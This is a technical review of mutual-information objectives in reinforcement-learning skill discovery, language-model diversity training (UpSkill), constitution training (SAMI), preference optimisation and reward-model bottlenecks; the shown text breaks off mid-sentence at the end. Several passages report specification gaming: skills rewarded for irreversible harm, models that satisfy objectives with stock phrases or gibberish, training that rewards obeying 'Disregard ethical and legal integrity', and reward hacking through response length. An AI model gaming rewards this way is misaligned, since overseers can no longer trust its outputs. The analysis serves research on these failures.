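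On the same runner, DIAYN learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to jump and walk along many kinds of curve, though never in a straight line. Some skills solved standard benchmark tasks that the agent had never received a reward for.

### Four poses a millimetre apart

Suppose a robot arm has four labels and learns to hold a different pose for each, with each pose a millimetre from the next. If its sensors can distinguish the poses, the classifier is always right. Then H(Z) is 2 bits and H(Z|S) is 0, so the mutual information is 2 bits, the most that four labels allow. Four skills for stacking blocks, pouring water, opening a drawer and waving can't score higher.

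The four useful skills will probably score lower than the poses, which differ from almost the first step. Until the arm's movements diverge, the classifier can only guess, and the reward is 0. If the useful skills take 10 steps out of 100 to become distinguishable, they average 1.8 bits per step, out of a maximum of 2.

Eysenbach and colleagues knew that a classifier can tell skills apart even when they differ only slightly, so they added a bonus for random actions. The randomness makes the arm jitter, which causes the classifier to confuse neighbouring poses, so the skills have to move further apart to stay recognisable. But if the jitter is about a millimetre, the classifier almost never confuses poses a centimetre apart, and the bonus does not push them any further apart.

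The reward also doesn't penalize harm. A skill that drops a glass earns as much as one that puts it on a shelf. Irreversible damage can even increase the reward, because if only one skill breaks the glass, the pieces on the floor identify that skill for the rest of the episode, whatever the arm does next.

### What the skills are optimal for

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which skills the objective would select if the agent could choose freely among all possible behaviours. They describe each behaviour by the share of time the agent spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. In a world with three states, a behaviour might be (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), a point in a triangle. The points the agent can achieve form a shape with flat sides and corners.

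If a reward depends only on the state, a behaviour's average reward is a weighted sum of its time shares. Some corner therefore always achieves the maximum, and every corner is the best choice for some reward. The mutual information is

I(S;Z) = average over skills of the divergence between ρ(s|z) and ρ(s),

where ρ(s|z) is the skill's distribution over states and ρ(s) is the average over all skills. Maximising it puts probability only on the behaviours furthest from the average, and these lie at corners. Every skill that the objective finds is therefore optimal for some reward.

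However, maximising the objective doesn't find all the optimal behaviours. At the maximum, every skill in use is equally far from the average. Each new skill therefore adds an equation that the average must satisfy, and barring coincidences it can satisfy only as many equations as there are states. A world with ten states and four actions can have up to 4¹⁰ corners, more than a million, but maximising the objective yields at most ten distinct skills, and any further labels duplicate them.

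Being optimal for some reward guarantees little. Holding a pose is optimal under a reward for exactly that pose, and driving into a wall is optimal under a reward for hitting walls. If an agent can quickly reach any state and stay there, the mutual information is highest with one skill per state, each of which goes to its state and stops. The theorem is compatible with this set of skills.

In the paper's main result, Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the skills' average state distribution is the best starting point for later training if an adversary chooses the reward after the skills are finished. It minimises the worst-case loss, which is the agent's remaining shortfall from the best possible reward after it adapts, plus a penalty for how far its state distribution had to move. An agent can start from this average distribution by picking a skill at random and running it.

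They concede that the adaptation step is idealised because it adjusts the time shares directly. Real training adjusts a network's weights and has to explore to learn the effects of a change. The worst case also covers every possible reward on states, including those nobody would choose, so the agent prepares for harmful tasks as carefully as for useful ones.

### Distance instead of distinguishability

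METRA, a method that Seohong Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the problem of the four poses. Its diagnosis is that mutual information makes skills recognisable without making them cover much of the world. METRA therefore rewards distance. It learns a map φ that turns each state into a short list of numbers, and each skill z is a direction in that space. The reward for moving from s to s′ is

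(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,

which is how far the step went in the skill's direction. The map must not place consecutive states more than 1 apart. Over an episode the rewards add up to the total distance travelled along z, so a high score requires states that take many steps to reach. A pose one step away can earn at most 1, but a hundred steps of running can earn up to 100.

*COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage by dividing the floor under a simulated ant into unit squares and counting those reached. DIAYN's skills together reached about four squares, and METRA's reached more than a thousand.

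METRA seemed to show that mutual information was the wrong starting point. In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), including DIAYN's first author, challenged this. They pointed out that METRA's algorithm limits step length only on average, not for every step. In a trained ant, the average squared step length was 0.988, and individual steps varied widely around it. With this looser limit, training φ approximately maximises a bound, much like InfoNCE, on the information between skills and transitions. When they replaced METRA's training of φ with the contrastive version, the ant covered just as much ground.

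They then built a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF), and compared it with METRA on six simulated robot tasks. Each method did better on some tasks. CSF matched METRA's coverage on the two-legged runner and a humanoid. The two also performed about equally when a second controller used their skills for new tasks, although METRA was slightly better at making the humanoid reach goals.

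The reply only partly vindicates mutual information, because CSF doesn't use it to reward the agent. The contrastive bound has two parts, a bonus for moving in the direction of the agent's own label and a deduction for movement that would also fit other labels. Like METRA, CSF trains φ on both parts but rewards the agent with the bonus alone. When Zheng and colleagues added the deduction to the reward, CSF failed to discover skills. This makes sense, since the full bound grows very little once a label is easy to recognise, while the bonus alone keeps growing as the agent moves farther. They accurately describe the bonus as a lower bound on an information bottleneck, I(S,S′;Z) − I(S,S′;φ(S′)−φ(S)), but this is a different objective from mutual information.

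The scoring function also mattered. Replacing the product (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z with any of three alternatives ruined performance, even though each can be used in a bound on the same mutual information. Tschannen and colleagues had found something similar with images. CSF seems to work largely because of the notion of distance in its scoring function.

### Guidance from people

Distance, like distinguishability, is unrelated to what people want. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (Rho, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that when METRA was run on a humanoid with 69 controls, the arms, legs, torso and head moved independently and at random. On simpler bodies METRA produces sensible-looking movement, but it explores dangerous ground as readily as safe ground.

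COLLIE tries to correct this with a small number of labels. During training, it selects short stretches of behaviour unlike those already labelled and requests a label of bad, neutral or good for each. For any new state, it then finds the nearest example of each kind in the space that φ defines, converts the three distances into a weight between 0 and 2, and multiplies METRA's reward by that weight. A state right beside a bad example and 3 units from the other two gets a weight of 0.14. If the state is right beside the good example instead, the weight is 1.86, so the same movement receives about fourteen times as much reward.

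In the main experiment, the ant had to learn varied skills under one of three restrictions: head north, stay within a certain range, or avoid holes in the floor. COLLIE received 40 labelled stretches of 20 steps each. A program with access to the restriction labelled a stretch as bad if even one state broke it. Luan and colleagues scored each method by the number of safe squares its skills visited minus the number of unsafe ones, averaged over five runs.

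| Method | North | Range | Holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| METRA | −1,426 | −1,247 | 1,179 |
| COLLIE | 1,333 | 362 | 1,149 |
| COLLIE with hand-written weights | 1,381 | 621 | 1,296 |

Forty labels turned a large negative score into a large positive one on two of the three tasks. With only ten labels, the score for heading north was still 801, though it varied a lot between runs. On the task with holes, COLLIE did no better than METRA, which had no guidance. Safe squares can offset unsafe ones in that task's score, so an ant that explores widely does well even if it sometimes falls into a hole.

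The weight is also never negative. A dangerous area gives the agent less reward than a safe one, but the agent loses nothing by crossing it if there is open ground beyond. This may explain the results of a later test that penalised entering forbidden areas. On the range task, COLLIE's average skill scored −913, compared with −1,149 for METRA and −596 for the hand-written weights. The method also assumes that neighbouring states are about equally desirable, so labels spread badly across a cliff edge, where a single step separates a good state from a terrible one.

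Preferences between pairs of behaviours can also guide skill discovery. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, give the example of a humanoid that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back, which reaches the goal but not in a way that anybody wants. They add a reward learned from preferences to a distance-based discovery reward, with a weight α that sets the balance. In a round room with four hazardous areas, a second controller used the finished skills to reach random goals without being told about the hazards. It reached 98.5% of the goals at an average hazard cost of 6.7, compared with 99.5% at an average hazard cost of 12.0 when the skills were learned without preferences. When the training used only 40 preferences, the skills were no better aligned than unguided ones. A program again supplied most of the preferences, and the human check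 relied on 1,400 judgements by the researchers themselves.

A preference shows which of two behaviours is better but not what kind of behaviour either one is. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026), by the same team, addresses this by having people sort stretches of behaviour into named types, such as running or kicking a ball, or mark them as irrelevant. Part of each skill label is reserved for one of these types, and the agent gets more reward when a classifier trained on people's answers recognises the right type. This ties the labels to types that people have named, whereas DIAYN's classifier learns from whatever the agent does, so its labels can come to mean anything. In a navigation test, the preference method began to miss whole types of behaviour once there were four or more, while the new method covered up to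 sixteen. When the researchers labelled behaviour themselves, they disagreed with the simulated labeller 30% of the time, which is a reason for caution about every result that uses simulated feedback.

Rho and colleagues base the skills on recorded human movement. They first train an encoder on 20 motion recordings so that it maps each recording to its own direction. They then freeze a copy of the encoder and train a humanoid with DIAYN's reward. When the skill label points towards a recording of running, the humanoid earns reward for running, and labels between the recordings produce variations. The humanoid learned to walk, run, sidestep and punch, although DIAYN's reward on its own can be satisfied by skills that differ by only a millimetre of movement.

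Other methods use safety rules written in advance, but Hussonnois and colleagues object that fixed rules can't cover hazards nobody foresaw. Still others use guidance from language models and videos, which Rho and colleagues find too general to control a complicated body.

### UpSkill and repeated attempts by language models

*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied skill discovery to language models. Training a model to answer correctly on the first attempt tends to make its attempts alike, so asking again helps little. But in programming or formal proof, where a computer can check every answer, one success in several attempts is enough. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct.

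UpSkill puts a label such as "Strategy 3" in front of the question and rewards the model for text that depends on the label. For question x, label z and response tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the reward is

Σ log { p(yₜ | x, z, earlier tokens) / average over all labels z′ of p(yₜ | x, z′, earlier tokens) }.

This is added to a reward for correct answers. In use, the model answers once under each label.

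Shah and colleagues treat the average of this sum as an estimate of the mutual information between label and response, but the average can be far too high. The denominator weights all labels equally at every token, even after earlier tokens have revealed which label is in use. A distinctive way of marking each step can therefore earn reward every time it appears, although its first appearance already revealed the label. With five labels, the mutual information can be at most 1.61 nats (2.32 bits), but the reported average was 8.05 in two of the training runs.

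The link to pass@k is easiest to see with two attempts. If each succeeds half the time independently, at least one succeeds 75% of the time. If one strategy always works on a problem and the other never does, the average success rate is still 50%, but pass@2 is 100%. Shah and colleagues generalise this. With I for the mutual information between label and response, they prove that

1 − exp(−C₁η²I²) ≤ share of the possible improvement achieved ≤ 1 − exp(−C₂I),

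where the possible improvement is the gap between the original model's pass@k and 100%. The upper bound means that large gains require a lot of mutual information. The lower bound is supposed to show that mutual information brings gains, but it depends on η, which measures how much a change in the text must change the chance of success. If the strategies differ only in wording, η is zero and the guarantee disappears. The proof also assumes that the strategies average out to the original model.

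The method behaved as the theory suggests in a small arithmetic game, where a tiny model had to combine two digits to make a third. When trained for correctness alone, the model succeeded 79.3% of the time whether it had one attempt or five. With the mutual information reward, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with one attempt but 89.7% with five, because it had learned to use different operations for different labels. However, an ordinary penalty for straying from the starting model worked even better, giving 90.8% with one attempt and 94.0% with five, without any reward for mutual information.

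The main test used 500 grade-school word problems and five labels. The table shows the run with the highest pass@5 for each kind of training.

| Model | Training | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | None | 53.4% | 86.0% |
| | Correctness | 58.5% | 89.8% |
| | Correctness and mutual information | 64.7% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | None | 77.0% | 90.4% |
| | Correctness | 84.2% | 93.2% |
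| | Correctness and mutual information | 78.0% | 94.0% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen 1.5B | None | 31.2% | 70.4% |
| | Correctness | 36.2% | 75.6% |
| | Correctness and mutual information | 20.4% | 60.6% |

Qwen clearly improved, but it is doubtful that diversity was the reason. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose more than its pass@5 did, and the share of problems on which most of the five attempts were correct rose from 60.2% to 69.4%. The run in the table also had an average mutual information reward of only 0.43, while the two runs that averaged 8.05 had a slightly lower pass@5. Llama's gain over correctness training was four problems out of 500, while its accuracy on a single attempt was six points lower, and the smallest model got worse.

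These results also come only from the runs that went well. Shah and colleagues tried twelve configurations with the mutual information reward and left out seven, either because training had collapsed or because the reward hadn't risen. In a common form of collapse, the model wrote a different kind of gibberish under each label, so the labels were perfectly recognisable but the answers were useless.

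Even without collapse, Shah and colleagues noticed that the differences were often superficial, such as changes in formatting or paraphrase. One Qwen model answered in Spanish under one label, in Chinese under another and in programming syntax under a third. In a Llama model, the first label produced chaotic, self-referential answers that were right 54.6% of the time, while the other four were right 72% to 79% of the time. Raising the number of labels to ten or twenty did not improve pass@k, and a version that compared meanings instead of tokens was unstable. Shah and colleagues say that asking the model directly for an algebraic or a geometric solution is a better way to get strategies with a recognisable meaning.

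## Training a model to follow written principles

UpSkill's labels, such as "Strategy 3", have no meaning until training gives them one. Written principles differ because a language model's training text already contains many descriptions and examples of behaviours. Fränken and colleagues rely on this in SAMI (Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information), their 2024 method for training a model to follow a constitution, a set of written principles in its prompt. They assume that a base model, one trained only to predict text, already has a weak statistical link between a principle and the matching behaviour. SAMI strengthens this link by raising I(response; constitution | user's prompt). It needs no example answers and no labels that mark one response as better than another.

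### Scoring every response under every constitution

The method has five steps:

1. A language model writes some principles and an opposite for each, such as brief summaries and summaries full of unnecessary details.
2. A program builds constitutions by choosing either the principle or its opposite each time. Two principles give four possible constitutions.
3. For each user's prompt, the program draws two constitutions, and the model in training writes one response under each.
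4. The program computes how probable each response is under each constitution.
5. Training raises the probability of each response under its own constitution, relative to the mismatched combinations.

Suppose the probabilities in step 4 are as follows:

| | Under constitution 1 | Under constitution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Response written under 1 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Response written under 2 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

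In each row, the matched probability is 0.02 and the average is 0.0125, a ratio of 1.6, so the score is log₂ 1.6 = 0.68 bits. This score is InfoNCE with two candidates, so it cannot exceed 1 bit. If training lowers the mismatched probabilities from 0.005 to 0.001, the score rises to 0.93 bits.

Comparing across a row tests whether a response fits its own constitution better than the other constitution. SAMI also compares down each column, which tests whether a constitution makes its own response more probable than the other response. In this table, the column comparison also gives 0.68 bits. The objective averages the two comparisons.

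The column comparison is less reliable when one response is more probable than the other regardless of the constitution. Suppose the second response is short, which makes it ten times as probable as before under both constitutions (0.05 and 0.2). The rows still give 0.68 bits, but the columns now average only 0.08 bits, because the short response is more probable than the long one even under the long one's constitution. Fränken and colleagues derive the column comparison by assuming that all responses to a prompt are equally probable overall, which is rarely true of real text. They also say that their adjustment for length in the columns implicitly rewards longer responses.

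SAMI repeats the procedure for three rounds. Each round collects responses from the latest model but restarts training from the original one. In the first two experiments, the last round took only six gradient steps (small adjustments to the model's weights) on 768 examples.

### Three experiments from 2024

For dialogue, Fränken and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on opening messages from a public dataset of conversations with an assistant, without using the dataset's preference labels. Claude Opus wrote the principles for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers shortened them by hand. They also discarded training responses that began with "I'm sorry" so that the model wouldn't learn to evade questions.

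In the second experiment, Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B had to summarise Reddit posts concisely and comprehensively. The third trained Llama-3-70B on fifteen more varied principles for summaries, such as talking like a pirate, and tested it on five principles it hadn't seen in training.

GPT-4 judged which of two responses, shown in shuffled order, better followed the constitution. Because GPT-4 tends to prefer long answers, Fränken and colleagues corrected the dialogue results for length. They computed one win rate for cases where the trained model's answer was longer than the base model's and another for the rest, then averaged the two. They didn't correct the summary results, because concision was one of the principles for summaries.

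| Task and trained model | Writer of the principles | Wins against its own base model | Wins against Mistral-7B-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue, Mistral-7B | Claude Opus | 66% | 54% |
| Harmless dialogue, Mistral-7B | Claude Opus | 77% | 57% |
| Summaries, Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-instruct | 71% | 47% |
| Summaries, Mistral-7B | Claude Opus | 70% | 44% |
| Summaries, Mixtral-8x7B | Mistral-7B-instruct | 63% | 65% |
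| Summaries, Mixtral-8x7B | Claude Opus | 62% | 68% |
| Varied summaries, Llama-3-70B, learned principles | Claude Opus | 68% | not tested |
| Varied summaries, Llama-3-70B, held-out principles | Claude Opus | 67% | not tested |

The Llama figures are for a version that reasoned about the constitution before writing its summary. Without this reasoning, the win rates were 60% for learned principles and 63% for held-out ones.

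The gains over the base models are solid. Asked how to pick a lock, base Mistral gave instructions, while the trained model recommended a locksmith. But base models are easy to beat. In one published example, base Mistral repeats the same sentence about a jealous girlfriend until it reaches the length limit, and almost any coherent summary would be better, regardless of the principles used.

Mistral-7B-instruct, which had ordinary instruction training, is a fairer baseline. Fränken and colleagues conclude from the dialogue results that SAMI aligns models better than instruction tuning, which seems too strong. With 250 prompts per test, the standard error of a win rate is about 3 points, so a 54% win rate could easily be chance and 57% is only just convincing. (The abstract gives the range as 55% to 57%.) On summaries, the trained Mistral lost to this baseline slightly more often than it won.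 Mixtral won clearly, but it was already slightly ahead before SAMI training.

Whether a strong or a weak model wrote the principles made almost no difference, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a strong model without relying on a stronger one. The result for held-out principles is also encouraging, although some of them, such as being satirical or sarcastic, are close to the "humorous" principle used in training.

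### Opposites, swaps and stock phrases

SAMI rewards a model equally for following a principle and for following its opposite. In the dialogue experiment, half of the possible constitutions contained the instruction "Disregard ethical and legal integrity", and SAMI rewarded harmful answers under those constitutions as much as harmless answers under the others. The method therefore trains a model to follow whatever constitution it is given, and whoever writes the prompt chooses the constitution. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that SAMI could train models to follow harmful principles, and they kept their dialogue responses out of the public repository for this reason, but they expect the benefits of steerable models to outweigh the risk.

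Relabelling doesn't change mutual information, so a high score on the objective doesn't show that a model has matched the right behaviour to the right principle. A model that gives vague answers when the constitution requires detail, and detailed answers when it requires vagueness, can score as well as one that follows the constitution.

Only the base model's associations can prevent such a swap, because training strengthens whatever the model already tends to write under each constitution. If its answers are slightly more detailed under the principle that asks for detail, training enlarges that difference, but it would also do so if they were slightly less detailed. Fränken and colleagues say that SAMI needs at least a weak initial connection between the principles and "appropriate behavior", but the objective does not depend on whether the connection is appropriate.

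The response doesn't have to follow the principle in substance, since any recognisable trace of the constitution counts. Suppose a stock phrase appears in half of the responses under one constitution and in 1% under the other. Each time it appears under the first, the phrase alone adds log₂(0.5/0.255) = 0.97 bits. The maximum is 1 bit, so also behaving differently would add almost nothing.

Some of the published responses echo or mention the constitution. Asked for a pumpkin pie recipe under a constitution that required "detailed and insightful" answers, the trained model described its answer as "a detailed and insightful recipe", though it had the same number of steps as the untrained model's recipe and one fewer ingredient. Asked about pranks with a pen, the trained model began its refusal with "As per the constitution". These are only two examples, and the objective may not have caused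 them, but the untrained model didn't write this way under the same constitution.

In an extreme version of the same problem, the model writes a different kind of nonsense for each constitution, as in UpSkill's collapsed runs. Fränken and colleagues warn that a model trained too long, or without a constraint keeping it near its starting point, may lose its ability to write and produce "gibberish" instead. They therefore take very few gradient steps, especially in the early rounds. The usual alternative is to penalize divergence from the original model's probabilities, but this complicated the algorithm and didn't help in their initial tests. Stopping early preserves the base model's fluency and associations, which SAMI depends on, but it also limits how well the model can learn the principles. The mutual information keeps rising, so deciding when to stop requires some other criterion.

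### Attempts to extend SAMI

*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (Govande, 2024) compared SAMI with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of responses, one marked as preferred, on subjects from coding to roleplay. With GPT-4 as the judge, SAMI's responses followed the stated principles better than DPO's in 57.5% of cases. When GPT-4 judged the same models' general quality without being given the principles, every win rate was between 49% and 51%. Training had made the model easier to steer without improving its unsteered responses, as one would expect from an objective that treats a principle and its opposite alike.

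Govande first tried to train Llama-3.1-8B on its own responses, as SAMI is meant to do, but the base model gave too weak a signal. Govande then used responses written by its instruction-trained version instead. People's judgements about good answers may therefore have entered the data through that model.

In a second experiment, Govande trained Mistral-7B on mathematics with two principles, "Think step by step" and "Write in LaTeX" (a typesetting language). SAMI raised accuracy on grade-school problems by 1.1 points, compared with 3.2 points for plain training on the step-by-step answers. With ten attempts per problem, the gains were 3.9 and 10.1 points. Govande suspects that SAMI improved accuracy less because it treated both principles as equally important. A principle about formatting can add as many bits of mutual information as one about reasoning, and it is probably easier to follow.

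*ENIGMA* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2025) adds a SAMI-style term to reinforcement learning. The model's main reward was for formatting its reasoning and answer correctly, so the principles mostly shaped the content. The principles were the editorial policies of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, where the researchers work. A language model wrote the opposites of these principles.

Before training, Seneque and colleagues measured how strongly text was associated with each set of principles. The genuine policies scored 6.39, and the first set of opposites, mostly simple negations that reused the original wording, scored 3.97. Rewriting the opposites with different wording and concrete procedures lowered their score to about zero. This raised the combined index for choosing principles from 0.72 to 1.96, although the genuine policies and their score hadn't changed. Such an index depends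 on the contrast between two texts, so changing the vocabulary of the opposites can improve it without making the policies any better.

Seneque and colleagues also measured how much each principle helped a model predict correct worked answers, and this measure gave the opposite result. An opposite helped more than a genuine policy in about 93% of comparisons with the first set and about 73% with the rewritten set. They suggest that this is because the reference text contains the right answer, which even a "negative" instruction can make more likely. Whatever the cause, it isn't safe to assume that a small model's associations with a principle point in the right direction.

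They report that training a model with one billion parameters raised its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, by 6.92 points, or 51% in relative terms. This implies a rise from about 14% to 21%, which is still below the 25% expected from random guessing among GPQA's four options. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving answers in the required format. The 12-point gain on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, is harder to explain this way.

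### Preference training read as mutual information

Ordinary preference training can also be seen as maximising mutual information. *InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) takes the response as one variable and a label for whether people chose or rejected it as the other. Both depend on the prompt.

To see the connection, let ρ be the factor by which training has changed a response's probability, so that ρ = 2 means the response has become twice as likely as it was in the starting model. DPO then predicts that people chose response w over response l with probability

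ρ(w)^β / (ρ(w)^β + ρ(l)^β),

where β is a setting that controls how far the model may move. Training raises the logarithm of this probability. The expression is a true candidate's share of the total score, so DPO has the form of InfoNCE with two candidates. If β = 1 and training has doubled the chosen response's probability and halved the rejected one's, the share is 2/2.5 = 0.8. This is worth 0.68 bits, as in the example with two constitutions.

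The similarity is imperfect because the derivation treats the rejected response as a random draw from the starting model, but in real data it is a response that lost a comparison. More importantly, swaps change DPO's score but not SAMI's. A model that had learned everybody's preferences backwards would carry as much information about the labels as one that had learned them correctly, but DPO would give its predictions a share of 0.2 and a score of −1.32 bits. Human labels determine which response counts as better, and the model can't reinterpret them because DPO's scoring rule always treats a rise in probability as "chosen".

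Xiao and colleagues used this reading to look for a better estimator. DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen response along with that of the rejected one, since it needs only the gap between them to grow. InfoPO replaces InfoNCE with another bound on mutual information, which leads to the loss

−log π(w) + π(l)/π₀(l),

where π is the current model's probability for a response and π₀ is the starting model's. The first term directly rewards keeping the chosen response likely. The second loses its force as the rejected response becomes rare. When that response is a hundredth as likely as it was at the start, InfoPO pushes it down with 1% of the initial strength. With β = 0.1 and the chosen response unchanged, DPO still pushes with 77%. In tests on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the chosen responses lost less probability under InfoPO, and Xiao and colleagues report better benchmark results,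 particularly for reasoning.

It is less clear that mutual information explains why preference training works, because other researchers derive the same methods from different variables. In *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) imagine one model that writes the preferred responses and another that writes the rejected ones. They interpret DPO, and reinforcement learning from human feedback more generally, as raising the trained model's mutual information with the first model and lowering it with the second. They start from the estimator MINE instead of InfoNCE, then replace MINE with a more stable estimator to make a new method.

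They also argue that such training can only amplify abilities that the base model already has. They prove that if the base model gives a correct answer zero probability, no reweighting can make that answer appear. But language models give nearly every text some probability. Raising an answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in two would count as amplification under this definition, though most people would call it a new ability.

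*Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025) reverses the sign by maximising a reward minus a penalty on the mutual information between prompt and response. The penalty makes the model use only the details of the prompt that earn reward. This does not contradict InfoPO, which couples the response with a label instead of the prompt. The penalty equals mutual information only if the model has to stay close to a single distribution of responses that is the same for every prompt. The paper recovers standard DPO by allowing comparison with a starting model whose responses depend on the prompt, but the penalty is then no longer mutual information.

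Two methods from 2026 add an information term to labelled preferences. One, *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), addresses boilerplate. A reply like "That's a great question" is probable after any prompt, so its high probability is weak evidence that it suits a particular one. The method computes log{π(y|x)/π(y)}, which compares the probability of response y with and without prompt x and is close to zero for boilerplate. If the chosen response is much more specific to the prompt than the rejected one, the method requires a smaller gap between their scores. Otherwise it requires a larger gap and keeps training on the pair. Labels still determine which response should score higher, and mutual information affects only how strongly training separates the scores.

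Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, give the model a list of weights, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. Their method, MI-EPO, raises two quantities:

I(response; weights | prompt) + weighted sum of I(response; feedback | prompt, weights).

The first quantity works like SAMI, but with numerical weights in place of principles. It rewards the model for responding recognisably to those weights. The feedback comes from reward models, separate models trained to predict people's judgements. A model that mistook each weight for the other would keep the first quantity but lose the second.

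Without the first quantity, MI-EPO reduces to the existing method MO-ODPO, so comparing the two methods shows what that quantity contributes. On a test of helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca-7B, the average match between the requested weights and the resulting rewards rose from 0.82 to 1.01 with MI-EPO, and the spread of rewards under the same weights fell from 0.62 to 0.29. On a similar test with Qwen3-8B, the improvements were much smaller, with the match rising from 0.64 to 0.68 and the spread falling from 0.57 to 0.52. Reward models provided both the training feedback and the test scores, so these figures may overstate how much a human reader would notice.

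### User profiles in place of principles

A description of the user can take the place of the constitution. Nam, Li and Jaques (2026), in *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, consider a request to explain random variables, which might come from someone with a mathematics PhD or a seventh-grader. In their method, MIPO, the base model writes one response with the right user description and another with a random description or none. DPO then trains the model to prefer the first response. Nobody has to compare the two, because the response written with the right description is assumed to be better.

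Unlike SAMI, MIPO doesn't calculate mutual information with the model in training. The reward that its training pairs imply is

log{π₀(response | prompt, user) / π₀(response | prompt)},

where π₀ is the frozen base model. Nam and colleagues suspect that a reward computed with the changing model would encourage it to manipulate its own probabilities without improving its answers. Freezing the scorer also rules out a later swap. If the trained model gave the seventh-grader the PhD's explanation, its reward would fall, just as a juror with fixed assumptions penalises the contrary witness.

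On three personalisation tests, models with 1 to 7 billion parameters improved by 3% to 16% over the same models with the user description in the prompt, and one small Qwen model improved by 51%. A version that used only prompts and responses raised scores on mathematics and multiple-choice questions by 1% to 4% on average, and by up to 20% for a small Llama model.

The frozen scorer preserves the base model's associations, and training exaggerates them. Suppose the model recommends a subtitled film to 60% of users who mention a PhD and to 30% of users overall. The reward multiplies the weight of that recommendation by 0.6/0.3 = 2 and the weight of the alternative by 0.4/0.7 = 0.57. If the penalty for departing from the base model has a weight of 1, the best policy under this objective recommends the subtitled film to 84% of users who mention a PhD. This is an improvement only if those users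 want the film.

Fisher, Neville and Park, in *Response-Aware User Memory Selection for LLM Personalization*, use mutual information without any training. Their method chooses which stored facts about a user to put in the prompt by measuring how much those facts reduce uncertainty about the model's response. They aim to find facts that matter even if they don't resemble the user's question. But a fact can make the response more predictable without making it more suitable, so the choice again depends on what the model associates with the fact.

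These methods differ most in what ties the responses to their intended meanings:

| Method | Variables whose information it raises or uses | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| SAMI | constitution and response | the base model's associations |
| MIPO | user description (or prompt) and response | the frozen base model's associations |
| InfoPO | chosen-or-rejected label and response | human preference labels |
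| Liao and colleagues | prompt and response, to set the required gap | labelled pairs |
| MI-EPO | weights and response, feedback and response | reward models |

*PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tests whether models can infer a user's preferences from past conversations. Across all the models, accuracy was 48.9% for preferences that fit common stereotypes about the user, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for preferences that went against the stereotype. An objective that strengthens a model's existing associations is therefore likely to help typical users most, and could make responses worse for users who don't fit the stereotypes. Accuracy was only 17.5% when the models had to distinguish other people's preferences from the user's own. Mutual information wouldn't help with this, because a response that reflects a friend's tastes can carry as much information about the conversation as one that reflects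 the user's.

*APM* (2026) makes prior associations useless for predicting what a user prefers. It describes each simulated user by a list of traits, such as being enthusiastic, and multiplies the list by a random matrix to get the user's preferences about responses, such as whether the user wants persuasive ones. An enthusiastic user may want persuasive answers under one matrix and dislike them under another. Reversing every sign in the matrix would reverse every preference, but a model that had never received feedback would still write the same responses, so the mutual information between traits and text would not change.

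## Information bottlenecks in reward models

Human labels show which of two responses people preferred, but not why. A reward model trained to predict these choices can therefore rely on anything that preferred responses tend to share, such as length, flattery or bullet points. A language model trained against that reward model exaggerates those features. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. In an experiment from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's responses, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

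An information bottleneck is an attractive remedy because nobody has to list the unwanted features in advance. The reward model compresses each response into a short internal representation, which should keep the information that predicts people's choices and discard the rest.

### The objective and its variational form

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 2000. If X is the input, Y the target and S the representation, the objective is to maximise

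I(S;Y) − β I(X;S).

The objective adds 1 for every bit the representation carries about the target and subtracts β for every bit it carries about the input. At β = 0, there is no penalty for keeping everything. When β is 1 or more, keeping information is never better than keeping none, because by the data-processing inequality the representation can't carry more information about the target than about the input.

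Neither quantity is feasible to compute for text, so Alexander Alemi and colleagues replaced both with bounds in 2016. A guesser that predicts the target from S gives a lower bound on I(S;Y), as in Barber and Agakov's method. The upper bound on I(X;S) uses a noisy encoder. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for every dimension of S, then draws the actual value at random from that bell curve. The penalty measures how far this curve is from a fixed prior, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. For one dimension, it is

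½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats.

An encoder that outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input has a KL penalty of zero and conveys no information about the input. If it outputs μ = 1 for half of the inputs and μ = −1 for the rest, with σ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.82 nats (1.18 bits), although the encoding conveys at most 1 bit about which half an input belongs to.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, applied this method to reward models. A language model reads the prompt and a response, and an extra layer outputs the means and spreads for up to 128 dimensions. A small network turns the sampled values into a reward r. For a chosen response w and a rejected response l, the loss is

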